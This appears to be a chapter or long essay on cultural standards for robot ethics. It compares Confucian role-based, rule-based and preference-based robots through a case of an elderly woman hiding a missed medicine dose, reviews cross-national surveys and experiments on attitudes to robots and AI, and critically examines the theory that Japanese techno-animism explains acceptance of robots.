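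How sharply a robot should criticise someone depends on their relationship and the offence. A thoughtful person may need only a hint, and the robot owes less moral attention to a stranger than to its own household. Zhu and colleagues accept that a rebuke would be unsuitable from a son to his father, but they doubt that robots will often be in the son's position. The long-term aim is for people to start questioning their own conduct without needing the robot to do it.

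Liu's robot is milder than the one Zhu and colleagues propose. It must never be insolent, dismissive or defiant, and it helps people improve only when they ask. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier version of Liu's principles in support of their view, but a robot that follows Liu's full list might decline to forge a signature and say nothing about the character of the person who asked. The same ancient texts support both robots, so calling a robot "Confucian" does not specify its conduct.

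Confucian ethics does not specify a country. Liu teaches in California, and Zhu and colleagues did their work at the Colorado School of Mines. In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) turn to Confucian ethics partly because they think movements such as libertarian capitalism have undermined care, equality and social justice. Choosing a tradition for its merits is different from inheriting one, so their robots are not evidence of what people in China expect.

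### The missed medicine under three standards

Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) point out in *Confucian robot ethics* that most work on machine morality relies on general rules or on maximising good outcomes. An approach closely related to the second is to satisfy people's preferences. The case of the woman who skips her medicine and wants to hide this from her daughter shows how these standards differ from a role-based one.

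A rule-based robot follows its rules, whatever its relationship with the woman. If the rule is never to disclose medical information without consent, it will tell neither the nurse nor the daughter about the missed dose. If the rule is to report every missed dose of certain drugs, it will inform everyone on the list. If the rule is not to lie, it may stay silent until the daughter asks, and she will then learn a good deal from its refusal to answer. The woman can at least find out in advance what the robot will do, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate every case, from a missed dose of insulin to a missed vitamin.

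A preference-based robot tries to give people what they want. If only the mother's wishes count, it keeps her secret, unless its designers tell it to consider what she would want after thinking it over. If it adds up the wishes of everyone involved, the daughter's wishes could outweigh the mother's if the daughter is anxious enough. Because this approach adapts best to the individual, it gives the robot little basis for telling the mother that she is making a mistake.

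A role-based robot must first establish its role in the house. If it assists the nurse, it may report to her, as Jenkins and Draper concluded, but it has no authority to tell the daughter. If it is a companion, it should talk to the woman herself, preferably when she pushes the pills aside rather than the next morning. A missed pill is hardly a moral offence, so the robot shouldn't blame her. A friend would ask why she skipped it, might learn that the tablets make her dizzy, and might also question the secrecy. If the daughter asks, the robot can tell her to speak to her mother, which is neither a lie nor a betrayal.

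A robot should not have the role of a second daughter. Liu deliberately leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents, although it is central to Confucian family ethics. A robot devoted only to its maker or adopted parent could be dangerous to everyone else.

Social roles are difficult to use as standards because most care robots will have several. The same robot may report to a nurse in the morning and keep a woman in its care company in the evening, and neither role determines which comes first. Liu encounters a version of this problem in *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, which asks people which virtue should win when honesty conflicts with loyalty, or obedience with righteousness. One case is robot-assisted suicide. The survey is a sensible way to find out what people think, but using it this way means that public preferences would help rank the virtues.

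So a workable role-based robot will probably also need rules, such as which role takes priority in an emergency, and information about what its user wants. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* (2022), Wen, Han and Williams argue for combining relational roles with ordinary rule-based norms. They built what they describe as the first computational system to put these roles at the centre of a robot's moral reasoning and speech.

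### Experiments on advice and rebuke

Where harmony matters more, people might respond better to a robot that hints at its advice than to one that states it outright. *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 320 participants in 160 teams, half Chinese and half American, with an average age of about 21. Participants of each nationality worked with a robot that gave its advice either implicitly or explicitly. The researchers measured how far people changed their decisions after hearing the robot's recommendation.

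As expected, compared with the Americans, the Chinese participants changed their decisions more when the robot's advice was implicit than when it was explicit. But despite China's long tradition of praising harmony, they also had more negative attitudes to robots and, as a result, relied less on the advice.

This is fairly good evidence that the same advice can have different effects in different places. It is weaker evidence about what standard the advice should meet. Indirect speech may preserve harmony by letting the listener save face, but people also hint because they are afraid or because hinting is the custom. A robot that gets people to follow its recommendations is well aligned only if the recommendations are good, and these results would be at least as useful for selling products as for nursing patients.

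*Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviews fifty studies, including two related experiments. In one, 16 Chinese and 16 German participants took advice from a robot made of Lego parts. The Chinese participants were more likely to accept implicit recommendations and found the robot more likeable and trustworthy. In the other, 92 people in Qatar met a mannequin with a screen for a head, which sometimes apologised when it did not know an answer. Arabic speakers preferred the apologetic version and felt closer to it than English speakers did. So people outside East Asia can also prefer considerate robots, and this preference can vary between language groups in the same country.

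In a third study, of 67 Americans and 68 Chinese, the Americans trusted both a robot assistant and a human one more than the Chinese did. The Chinese participants were more comfortable with either assistant when the researchers presented it as a member of their own group. This fits the Confucian idea that obligations are stronger among members of the same group, although people in most places probably trust insiders more.

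Lim and colleagues warn that the field suffers from low statistical power and inconsistent methods. With 16 people from each country, a few unusual participants can easily create a false national difference or hide a real one. The study of 320 people deserves much more weight, but its participants were mostly of student age, younger than the average user of a care robot.

*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments, with 316 participants in total, on two ways a robot can rebuke people. A norm-based rebuke appeals to a general rule, such as "cheating is wrong", while a role-based one appeals to what a good student or teammate would do. Any advantage of role-based language seems to depend on the circumstances. It may work better if people have had a chance to reflect on ethical principles, and it may do more to cultivate their character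 if they can then practise what the robot recommended.

A Confucian would predict roughly this, since self-cultivation takes reflection and practice, but so would a schoolteacher of any persuasion. A short experiment cannot show whether a robot makes someone more virtuous over the years. Zhu and colleagues themselves asked for tests of whether rebukes develop self-reflection and what Confucians call the heart of shame, an inborn tendency that can grow into a sense of right.

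Designing robots to use shame is risky. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, observes that English-language philosophy and psychology mostly regard shame as destructive, whereas Confucian philosophy and many East Asian communities associate it with moral growth. This might be a real cultural difference in how a robot ought to speak, or a factual disagreement in which either side could be wrong about what shame does to people. There is less disagreement about proportion. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), who tested human politeness strategies in robots that receive unethical commands, note that people expect a robot's response to fit the offence. People in any country are unlikely to listen to a robot that treats a minor lapse as a serious wrong.

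### Weak robots and attentive hosts

Some Japanese robots seem designed with harmony in mind. The roboticist Michio Okada builds what he calls "weak robots", which cannot do their job without help. His best-known example is a rubbish bin on wheels. It approaches litter but has no arms to pick it up, so it wobbles until somebody drops the litter in, then gives a small bow.

An ordinary engineer would give a robot trash bin an arm, but Okada leaves it out so that strangers briefly cooperate to clean a room. He has explained the idea by comparing his robots to babies, who can do very little yet get a great deal done by involving the adults around them. If this psychological argument is right, the bin should work wherever people respond to babies, and Japanese harmony is not needed to explain it. The bin does fit the idea of harmony, since the robot and the people differ in what they can do and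 the difference brings them together.

Lim and colleagues describe an experiment by Okada and other researchers in which 120 Americans and 141 Japanese encountered these bins. Participants from both countries preferred a group of robots to a single one, and the Japanese liked the group more than the Americans did. Lim and colleagues relate this difference to Japan's more collectivist culture. But a modest difference in liking doesn't show harmony, which would require people to treat one another better when the bins are around.

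Weakness would also be questionable as a standard for every robot. A companion robot that forgets what the red pill is for, and has to ask, might get the woman to think about her medicine without nagging her. But if she forgets too, she may end up in hospital, even though she and the robot remain in harmony.

Anticipatory hospitality is a clearer case of designers themselves citing a tradition. *Omotenashi* is the Japanese practice of noticing what guests need and providing it before they ask. According to Gray, leaders in Japan's robot industry are designing "empathetic algorithms" to reproduce it. Gray treats such references as a vocabulary roboticists use to understand and justify their work, not as proof of a single Japanese worldview. The vocabulary may well guide a designer deciding whether a robot should wait for an order. It may also make a common commercial aim sound like a cultural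 tradition, since online shops everywhere try to predict what customers want.

These leaders cite hospitality, which can conflict with the other standards. Liu's robot helps with moral improvement only at a person's explicit request, so that it does not decide for itself what is good for her. A robot host has to guess what she needs, and to guess well it must watch her closely. A robot modelled on a good innkeeper would have the water and pills ready at eight o'clock, but because hosts are reluctant to criticise their guests, it might not tell her that she was being unfair to her daughter.

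### Harmony and hierarchy

Critics suspect that harmony mainly benefits those in charge, who can describe any complaint as a disturbance. They can point to many historical examples. The first article of Japan's Seventeen-Article Constitution, traditionally dated to 604, praises harmony, and the third requires obedience to imperial commands. Kitano notes that the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government of early modern Japan, used Confucian thought and the samurai code to secure its rule. All but friendship among the five Confucian relationships plainly rank one person above the other.

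Kitano also describes a modern case, in which kidnappers in Iraq took a 24-year-old Japanese backpacker hostage after his government had advised people to leave. Many people in Japan condemned him and his family while his life was still in danger. He apologised to the government and society as he pleaded for his life, and after his death his parents apologised for the trouble. Kitano offers this as an example of an ethics that places social harmony above the individual. By the definition used here, it is better described as a failure of harmony, because the grieving parents could not express any anger they may have felt. But because people called it harmony, a robot that learned the word from their behaviour would learn to keep quiet.

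In Confucian thought, loyalty includes a duty to object, so harmony does not require silence. In the *Analects*, a loyal minister offers the ruler counsel. According to the *Classic of Filial Piety*, obeying a father's orders is not enough to make someone a good son, because a father needs someone to stop him from doing wrong. Yan Ying compared harmony to a soup made from different ingredients, and argued that a minister should point out the flaws in what a ruler approves.

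The duty to remonstrate does not remove the hierarchy. The *Analects* advises children to remonstrate with their parents gently and to remain respectful if their parents ignore them. A minister has a duty to speak, but that duty does not protect him from being executed for it.

A robot has no career or family to lose, so it could raise objections that a junior nurse would keep quiet about. But its owner or manufacturer can change its settings, and will be tempted to let it rebuke people of lower rank but not their superiors. A care home could have its robots shame residents who complain about the food and call the resulting calm "harmony". One way to tell this from real harmony is to check whether the robots also take the residents' complaints to the manager.

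Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?* reports a proposal to make robots "rites bearers", with role obligations instead of rights, to foster cooperation and mutual respect. The proposal's success would depend on whether the people in charge also had obligations.

The woman with the pills may want to keep the peace by hiding the missed dose because she does not want to be a burden, or because her daughter lost her temper the last time. A robot that kept the secret for the sake of harmony would be helping her conceal an illness, but if it reported her, she would learn to hide things from it as well. Someone who took the duty to remonstrate seriously would want the robot to urge her to talk to her daughter. If she was hiding the missed dose because of her daughter's temper, the robot should be willing to tell the daughter so, provided the mother agreed.

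## What surveys and experiments show about national attitudes to robots

Writers attribute the supposed Japanese love of robots to harmony, Shinto and comic-book heroes. For two decades, researchers have studied whether the Japanese do love robots, using questionnaires, reaction-time tests and games played for money. Each method can mislead, and some of the best-known results rest on weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

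### Ways of measuring an attitude

The usual questionnaire is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and other Japanese researchers developed in the early 2000s. People rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into three groups, which cover interacting with robots (such as feeling nervous about operating one in front of others), robots' influence on society (such as being bad for children), and robots with emotions. A high score means a negative attitude, but a low score means only that someone has few complaints about robots, not necessarily that they like them.

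Translation is a problem because "nervous" may be a stronger word in one language than in another. Researchers usually have a second translator put the translated questions back into the original language, then compare the result with the original questions. This catches mistakes, but it cannot guarantee that respondents in Osaka and Amsterdam mean the same thing by a rating of 4.

People also have different answering habits, and some tend to agree with whatever they read. Because many NARS statements are complaints about robots, a country with many such people would look hostile to robots, though it would look enthusiastic if the statements were compliments. *A Cross-Country Comparison of Attitudes toward Humanoid Robots* reports a survey of 610 people in Germany, the United States and India, in which Indians gave humanoid robots the highest ratings for empathy, expertise, reliability and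 trust. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they admire robots more or just give higher ratings.

People may also shade their answers to fit what they think others expect. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) tries to get around this by measuring speed. Participants sort pictures and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, robots share a key with bad words and humans share the other with good words. In another round the pairing is reversed. Someone who is slower when robots share a key with good words presumably associates robots with good things less than humans. The result is a D-score:

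D = (average time with robot and good paired − average time with robot and bad paired) / standard deviation of the response times

Scores run from −2 to 2. A score of about 0.15 indicates a slight preference for humans, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one.

The test measures associations with robots relative to humans, so a person who disliked humans would appear to like robots. It also measures associations, which are not the same as beliefs. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) mentions research in which heavy drinkers had negative associations with alcohol on the standard test, perhaps because society disapproves of drinking, but positive ones on a version designed to measure personal associations.

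Economic games put money at stake. In the trust game, the first player can either end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Researchers can measure how much less fairly people treat machines by making the second player a machine for some participants and a human for others. Games show behaviour as well as opinions, but an anonymous opponent on a screen has little in common with a household robot.

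Most of these methods also leave people to imagine their own robot. MacDorman and colleagues found that answers to questions about liking robots, which researchers normally combine into a single score, were only weakly correlated with one another. They suggest that a scientist may feel cold towards a laboratory robot but prefer it to people because it is fun to program. Participants who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them than those who knew something, possibly because they were picturing robots from films. If people in two countries picture different machines, their survey answers can differ even when they would feel the same way about the same robot.

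### Do the Japanese love robots?

In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues gave the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale (NARS) to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. The Japanese participants were the most worried about robots' influence on society.

In a larger study, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries, recruiting about half at universities and half from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. On the questions about interacting with robots, Americans were the least negative (1.49 on the five-point scale), followed by the British (1.67) and the Japanese (1.75). The Dutch, Germans and Chinese scored between 2.05 and 2.17, and the Mexicans 3.64,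 though there were only 21 of them. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that, contrary to popular belief, the Japanese were concerned about the effect of robots on society and particularly about emotional interactions with them.

The published averages barely support this conclusion, though other researchers often repeat it. On social influence, the Japanese scored 2.63. They were less worried than the Chinese, Germans, Mexicans and British, and almost exactly as worried as the Dutch. The only significant difference involving Japan was that Germans were more worried. The Japanese did have the most negative score on emotions (2.84), but the Americans, who are supposedly enthusiastic about robots, came second with 2.77.

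The mix of participants is another problem. Members of the robot-dog communities had more positive attitudes, and they made up 63 percent of the Americans and 60 percent of the Japanese but only 32 percent of the Dutch and 24 percent of the Mexicans. The statistical analysis included community membership, but a simple ranking of countries partly reflects the share of community members in each sample. The figures also contain an error. For interacting with robots, the paper gives the two Japanese groups averages of 3.23 and 2.07, which cannot combine to an overall average of 1.75. The study is reasonable evidence that the Japanese are not unusually positive about robots, but it doesn't support much more than that.

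MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. Because 95 percent of the Japanese participants were men, against about half of the Americans, the fairest comparison is between the men. The Japanese men had far more experience with robots, from reading about them to building them. They also felt slightly warmer towards them, at 0.94 against 0.42 on a scale from −5 to 5. But both groups clearly preferred people to robots, and their scores were identical on a test pairing robots with pleasant or unpleasant words. In a second test, which used silhouettes of weapons, both nationalities associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the association was somewhat stronger among the Americans.

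Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, used both the NARS and the IAT in Japan and the Netherlands. They recruited 669 people for two experiments, but only 320 completed both tasks. Of the 270 whose data were incomplete, 210 were Japanese, so those who remained may have been unusually patient.

In the first experiment, the Japanese participants scored 38.0 out of a possible 70 and the Dutch 43.6, where a lower score means a less negative attitude. The Dutch participants were about six years younger on average, and after adjustment for age and education the difference in scores fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). In the second experiment the totals were nearly equal, at 36.3 and 36.1. Diana and colleagues still found differences on some questions in both experiments,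 but not on the same ones. The Dutch were more negative about robots with emotions in the first experiment and about interacting with robots in the second.

The IAT showed a slight preference for humans over robots in both countries, with no significant difference between the countries. But each experiment had about 80 people per country, so it would often have missed a real difference of less than half a standard deviation. More surprisingly, Dutch people who criticised robots in the questionnaire also tended to favour humans on the IAT, whereas the two measures were unrelated among the Japanese. Perhaps some Japanese participants gave the answers they thought suited a robot-friendly country, or they may have had one robot in mind for the questionnaire and then seen different ones in the IAT.

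Researchers have compared Japan with the Netherlands three times, with different results each time. In 2005, the Japanese were more worried than the Dutch about robots' social influence. In 2007, the two groups were about equally worried. In 2022, they again did not differ on that point, but the Japanese were less negative on others. National values, as Hofstede describes them, change too slowly to explain these differences, which more likely reflect who happened to take part.

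The popular explanation, that the Japanese see many robots, does not help predict their attitudes either, because it has been used to explain opposite results. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that the Japanese were wary because they see so many robots and know their shortcomings. Diana and colleagues, who found the opposite, suggested that seeing so many robots makes robots seem natural.

### A cleaning robot in Germany and Japan

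More recent work avoids some of these problems by showing everyone the same machine. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany and Japan about a robot they would only pass in the street. Participants saw a picture of an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre tall and read a description of an encounter with it. They then answered questions about their feelings and beliefs, including how far they would accept such robots in their city, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). After excluding people who failed attention checks, the study had 176 participants in Germany and 169 in Japan, with a similar spread of ages and sexes.

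Germans accepted the robot slightly more, with an average of 5.74 against 5.44. The difference was statistically significant (p = .045), but that says little about its size. To judge the size, we can compare it with how much people in the same country differ from each other. The standard deviations were 1.52 in Germany and 1.25 in Japan, which combine to about 1.39. The effect size *d* is therefore

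*d* = (5.74 − 5.44) / 1.39 ≈ 0.22

Two bell curves with peaks that far apart overlap by about 91 percent (2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*). If we drew one German and one Japanese participant at random, the German would be more accepting about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. These figures are approximate because real answers on a seven-point scale do not form a perfect bell curve and many pairs would tie.

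Even this small difference is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points. Zeng and colleagues also compared the countries on 21 measures, and about one of those comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. But they cite an earlier study that also found lower acceptance of robots in Japan than in Germany. Both averages are well above the middle of the scale, so a city council in either country could expect most residents to tolerate the robot.

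The emotional differences were larger. The Japanese participants reported more fear and disgust and felt more threatened by the robot, averaging 3.19 for emotional threat compared with the Germans' 2.38. Yet they expected to enjoy it slightly more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful or warm they found the robot, or in how humanlike they wanted robots to be. The Germans had more experience using robots, which counts against explaining Japanese wariness by greater familiarity, though the question did not cover robots on television.

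Zeng and colleagues then looked at why people accepted the robot. They modelled each answer as a weighted sum of answers earlier in a causal order, plus an independent error term, and searched for the order that best fit the data. They placed acceptance last in this order and repeated the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of the participants. In both countries, people accepted the robot more if they thought others approved of it. In Germany, acceptance also depended directly on finding the robot useful and interesting and on not being angry about it. In Japan, it also depended directly on trust, surprise and the absence of fear.

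These findings do not yet give a manufacturer good reason to advertise clean streets in Ulm and reassure people in Nara. The method kept a link if it appeared in more than half of the resamples, so a link that appeared in 55 percent of them in one country and 45 percent in the other would look like a national difference. The researchers did not report testing whether the links differed in strength between the countries. When they also counted indirect effects, trust and social approval had the strongest positive influence in both countries. With this method, a shared cause can also look like a direct effect. For example, general anxiety may lead a person both to fear the robot and to reject it.

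### Where larger differences appear

Two other studies found differences that are harder to dismiss. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play either the trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, a similar game, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each played once, for money, against either a human or an AI. Participants read that the AI was being developed to care about outcomes much as humans do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had.

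The second player in the trust game already knows that the first has trusted them, so taking the 100 points is exploitation. In the United States, 75 percent of second players were fair to a human but only 34 percent were fair to an AI. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 percent. The Americans expected the AI to be no less cooperative than a human, but they minded exploiting it less. Americans who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 among the Japanese who did so.

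The difference seems to be about machines, not generosity in general, since people in the two countries treated other humans similarly. *Homo cooperans* (2026), a study of 101,123 people in 125 countries, likewise found that about two-thirds of people worldwide cooperate in a two-player game played for money.

The results of Karpus and colleagues suggest that the Japanese exploited the AI less than the Americans did, but this is clear only in the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at once, the Japanese also exploited the AI less, but the difference between countries was not significant. Their claim that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan is too strong. The Japanese, too, were less fair to the AI, by ten percentage points, and across the two games the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed in Japan.

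The reason is also unknown. Japanese participants may have been more inclined to credit the AI with feelings, more worried about their reputation, or more likely to imagine a person behind the machine. Animism is another popular explanation, but participants' religiosity made no systematic difference to their choices. The American pattern is not fixed either. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) calls people's lower cooperation with AI the "machine penalty", but its main finding is that cooperation in mixed groups of humans and AI depends on how the members behave, not on whether they are human.

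In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how people want machines to behave, which is closer to an alignment target than how people treat machines. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each person read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that monitors endangered species, and rated how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected with it.

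On a five-point scale, European Americans rated control at 4.21 and connection at 2.61, while Chinese participants rated them almost equally, at 3.72 and 3.81. African Americans were close to European Americans on control and fell between the two groups on connection. Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. 82 percent of Chinese participants chose an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 24 percent of European Americans, and 59 percent chose one that needs care from people, compared with 17 percent of European Americans.

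The table shows the size of these gaps, calculated as for the cleaning robot. The last column is the chance that a random member of the group with the higher average gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group.

| Measure | Averages | Gap in standard deviations | Overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a cleaning robot (Zeng and colleagues) | Germany 5.74, Japan 5.44 | 0.22 | 91% | 56% |
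| Feeling emotionally threatened by it (Zeng and colleagues) | Japan 3.19, Germany 2.38 | 0.55 | 78% | 65% |
| Importance of controlling AI (Ge and colleagues) | European Americans 4.21, Chinese 3.72 | 0.53 | 79% | 65% |
| Importance of connection with AI (Ge and colleagues) | Chinese 3.81, European Americans 2.61 | 1.15 | 56% | 79% |

A general tendency to agree cannot explain Ge and colleagues' result, because it would have raised the Chinese ratings of control as well as connection. The Chinese participants were younger, richer relative to their country and more often male, but the differences in ratings remained after adjusting for these factors. Social media data also provide some support. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) analysed about a million social media discussions of chatbots and voice assistants. Chinese users were generally positive and found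 voice-based and physically embodied assistants warmer and more competent, while Americans had a more functional and ambivalent view.

Even so, the Chinese participants wanted control, which they rated well above the middle of the scale. Each rating also came from a single question about imaginary systems, and someone who likes the idea of an AI that needs care might tire of one that asked for it every evening. In addition, "a sense of connection" may not mean the same in Chinese as in English.

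### Why the findings conflict

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different attitudes. The NARS measures worries, Zeng and colleagues asked about tolerating a street cleaner, Karpus and colleagues measured fairness to a program, and Ge and colleagues asked about an ideal. A person can score high on one and low on another without contradiction. Someone who half believes that a machine has feelings might both hesitate to cheat it and find it more frightening. That would fit the Japanese results in two of these studies, though nobody has tested both reactions in the same people.

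The contrast between East and West adds to the confusion. Ge and colleagues had no Japanese participants, so their results don't show what people in Japan want. Karpus and colleagues mention evidence that people in China, like Americans, find it more acceptable to mistreat an automated car than one with a human driver. The results for China are also mixed. In the experiment on robots' advice described earlier, the Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots than the Americans, whereas Ge and colleagues' Chinese participants wanted more connection with AI.

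Nationality may be a poor measure of culture. In *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots* (2021), Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska had people play Cyberball, a ball-tossing game that psychologists use to study exclusion, with a humanoid robot called iCub. People's own attitude to collectivism and how readily they attributed a mind to robots predicted how often they included the robot, but their nationality did not.

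Countries are still relevant, because collectivist values are more common in some than in others. If those values are what matters, national averages will differ only when the samples differ in them, which would roughly fit the mixed results across studies. However, the result comes from one game with one robot, and throwing a ball to iCub is very different from letting it manage one's medicine.

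Cirasa and Conti (2025) searched for studies of trust and cultural background in human–robot interaction and found 104 articles, of which seven met their criteria. None of the seven had people interact directly with a physical robot. This research also includes few older people. The cleaning-robot study covered a wider range of ages than most, but only ten of its 345 participants were 75 or over.

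## Whether animism explains Japan's approach to robots

Animism is still a popular explanation for Japanese people's supposed fondness for robots, although surveys give little reason to think they are unusually fond of them. *Animism* is the view that things such as trees, rocks and tools have a soul or spirit. *Techno-animism* extends this view to machines, so that people see a soul in a robot and treat it accordingly. If this explains how Japanese engineers design robots, then some of what people in Japan expect of a robot has religious roots, and companies elsewhere have less reason to adopt those expectations.

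### How the idea spread

In 1973 the anthropologist Tadao Umesao told an international congress of industrial designers in Kyoto that animism was still alive in Japan. He said the gods had once lived in plants, insects and fish, and had moved into buildings, machines and tools as towns replaced the countryside. As evidence, he cited the New Year customs of hanging straw ornaments on cars and putting rice cakes in front of the television. Kureha, who traced the history of the idea, found no earlier statement of it.

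Another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, coined the term "techno-animism" in 1983. He attributed it to Buddhism and contrasted East Asia with Western Europe, where Christianity had taught people to rank themselves above animals and machines. Two years later, the historian of science Mitsukuni Yoshida made a similar argument based on Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, and cited factory workers who named the robots beside them. The American anthropologist Anne Allison popularized the term in English with *Millennial Monsters* (2006), a book about Japanese toys and popular culture. That year, Robert Geraci wrote that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because in Shinto the world is full of sacred beings, including robots.

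Kitano, also writing in 2006, gives the most specific version. People in premodern Japan often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when they believed its spirit came alive. Kitano infers that a robot's spirit is linked to its owner's identity and exists only while the owner is using the robot. Such a spirit is very different from the independent mind of a rebellious robot in Western science fiction.

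Many Japanese roboticists repeat the idea. One told an interviewer that people in Japan's forest culture tend to see souls in things, unlike Europeans. Kureha separates three claims that usually arrive together:

1. The Japanese, unlike Westerners, treat artefacts as having souls and as friends.
2. They do so because of their traditional, and especially religious, views of nature and animals.
3. This attitude suits a future society with robots better than the Western one does.

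### Souls without friendship

People everywhere respond to some objects as if they were alive. They see living things in geometric shapes that move around a screen, and they treat computers as social partners. These responses are mostly automatic, and people don't go on to care for the shapes as they would for living things. Since these reactions occur across cultures, they cannot be what distinguishes Japan.

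People's considered opinions may differ more. Kureha cites a 1999 study in which Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish students to say that living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In a 2020 comparison, Japanese students were more likely than Americans to say that a soul can dwell in an object. These results support part of the theory. But the questions were about objects in general, and someone who answered yes may have been thinking of a grandmother's doll rather than a vacuum cleaner.

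People can also see a soul in something without being friendly to it. In one study, children who mistreated a robot saw it as humanlike and not as a mere machine. They abused it out of curiosity, for fun or because someone told them to.

Japanese folklore makes the same distinction. Kitano writes that the spirits of tools live in harmony with people, but folklore also includes *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a soul after long use and turn into gods or monsters. Some of them take revenge on humans. Stories about them date back at least to the Muromachi period (fourteenth to sixteenth centuries), so people saw souls in artefacts long before gods were said to have moved into televisions. Kureha suspects that supporters of techno-animism overlooked these stories because they were keen to trace it to an ancient harmony with nature.

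Japanese people do seem more willing to say that things can have souls, but this does not show whether they want robots in their homes. Someone who feared that a discarded tool would take revenge, for example, might prefer not to own a robot.

### Was there an ancient harmony to inherit?

Japan's forests are a good test of its supposed harmony with nature. According to the historian Conrad Totman, the country went through two deforestation crises before it industrialised, one in ancient times and one in the early modern period. It kept its forests after the second because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and planted trees, for practical reasons. The historian Katsutaka Hōjō describes a largely treeless countryside that lasted into modern times. People forgot it after the Second World War, when the hills turned green because cedars were planted and villagers moved away.

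Memorial services for whales are also often cited as an example of Japanese kinship with animals. The scholar of religion Ikuo Nakamura argues that the services arose from awe and dread of whales, and that people had no particular wish to live in harmony with them.

The religious history is also doubtful. Gygi points out in *Robot Companions* that scholars know very little about early Shinto, which makes it easy to project fantasies onto it. The picture of an egalitarian nature religion owes much to a group of Japanese intellectuals, active from the 1970s to the 1990s, who wanted to connect national identity with an original faith. Inken Prohl, who studied their writings, thinks it highly improbable that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that could usefully be called "animistic". Umesao gave his lecture just as this movement was beginning.

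Even if the beliefs were ancient, the timing would count against the animist explanation. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, notes that popular images of robots in 1930s Japan showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Shinto was hardly weaker then, since the state was promoting it. If Shinto makes people welcome robots, it should have done so before the war too.

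Geraci similarly reports that many factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots in the early 1980s, but gave this up as robots became numerous and lost their novelty. If the ceremonies came from a belief that everything has a spirit, they should not have stopped for that reason. But some drivers still take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray for a year without accidents, even though cars are no longer new. Perhaps people seek blessings for the machines that worry them, much as European fishing villages bless their boats.

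### Would techno-animism be good for a society with robots?

Someone could accept all this and still want to encourage techno-animism for its effects. Okuno thinks it would help with terrorism, war and environmental destruction by closing a gap between people and machines. Kureha reasonably replies that becoming attached to weapons is unlikely to prevent war.

Smoother adoption is a more plausible benefit. Japanese factories installed industrial robots in the 1980s with little resistance, and commentators often credited workers' habit of naming them. But many of those workers also had lifetime employment, so a robot did not threaten their wages. Kureha cites a robotics pioneer who makes this point, and adds that resistance could appear now that job security has declined. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing permanent and temporary workers in the same factories. If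 the temporary workers named their robots just as often but resented them more, job security would be the better explanation.

Another hope is that animism would stop people from vandalising robots. In 2015 someone in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that was hitchhiking across the United States. Believing that it had a soul might have stopped the attacker, but the study of children suggests that such beliefs do not reliably prevent abuse.

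The harms are also uncertain. The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that people come to prefer undemanding conversations with machines and end up lonelier. Kureha finds the evidence for serious harm insufficient so far, and social robots reportedly help autistic children and people with dementia. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that a robot deceives its owner if it seems to care about her. But many people who treat a robot as if it had a mind say, when asked, that it doesn't have one, so they are probably playing make-believe.

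Kureha accepts that children and people with dementia may be deceived, and wants their families and carers to protect them. This is a large exception, because they are among the main users of companion robots. The warmth that calms a confused patient may also mislead her. Kureha therefore recommends dealing with problems case by case, which is harder when people praise the tendency behind them as a national virtue.

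Kureha also warns roboticists that promoting an unfounded theory could hurt them later. Many Japanese parents who wanted their children to play fewer video games believed a poorly supported theory about "game brain". A similar scare about robots could easily spread, and roboticists would be badly placed to ask for evidence if they had promoted a theory without it.

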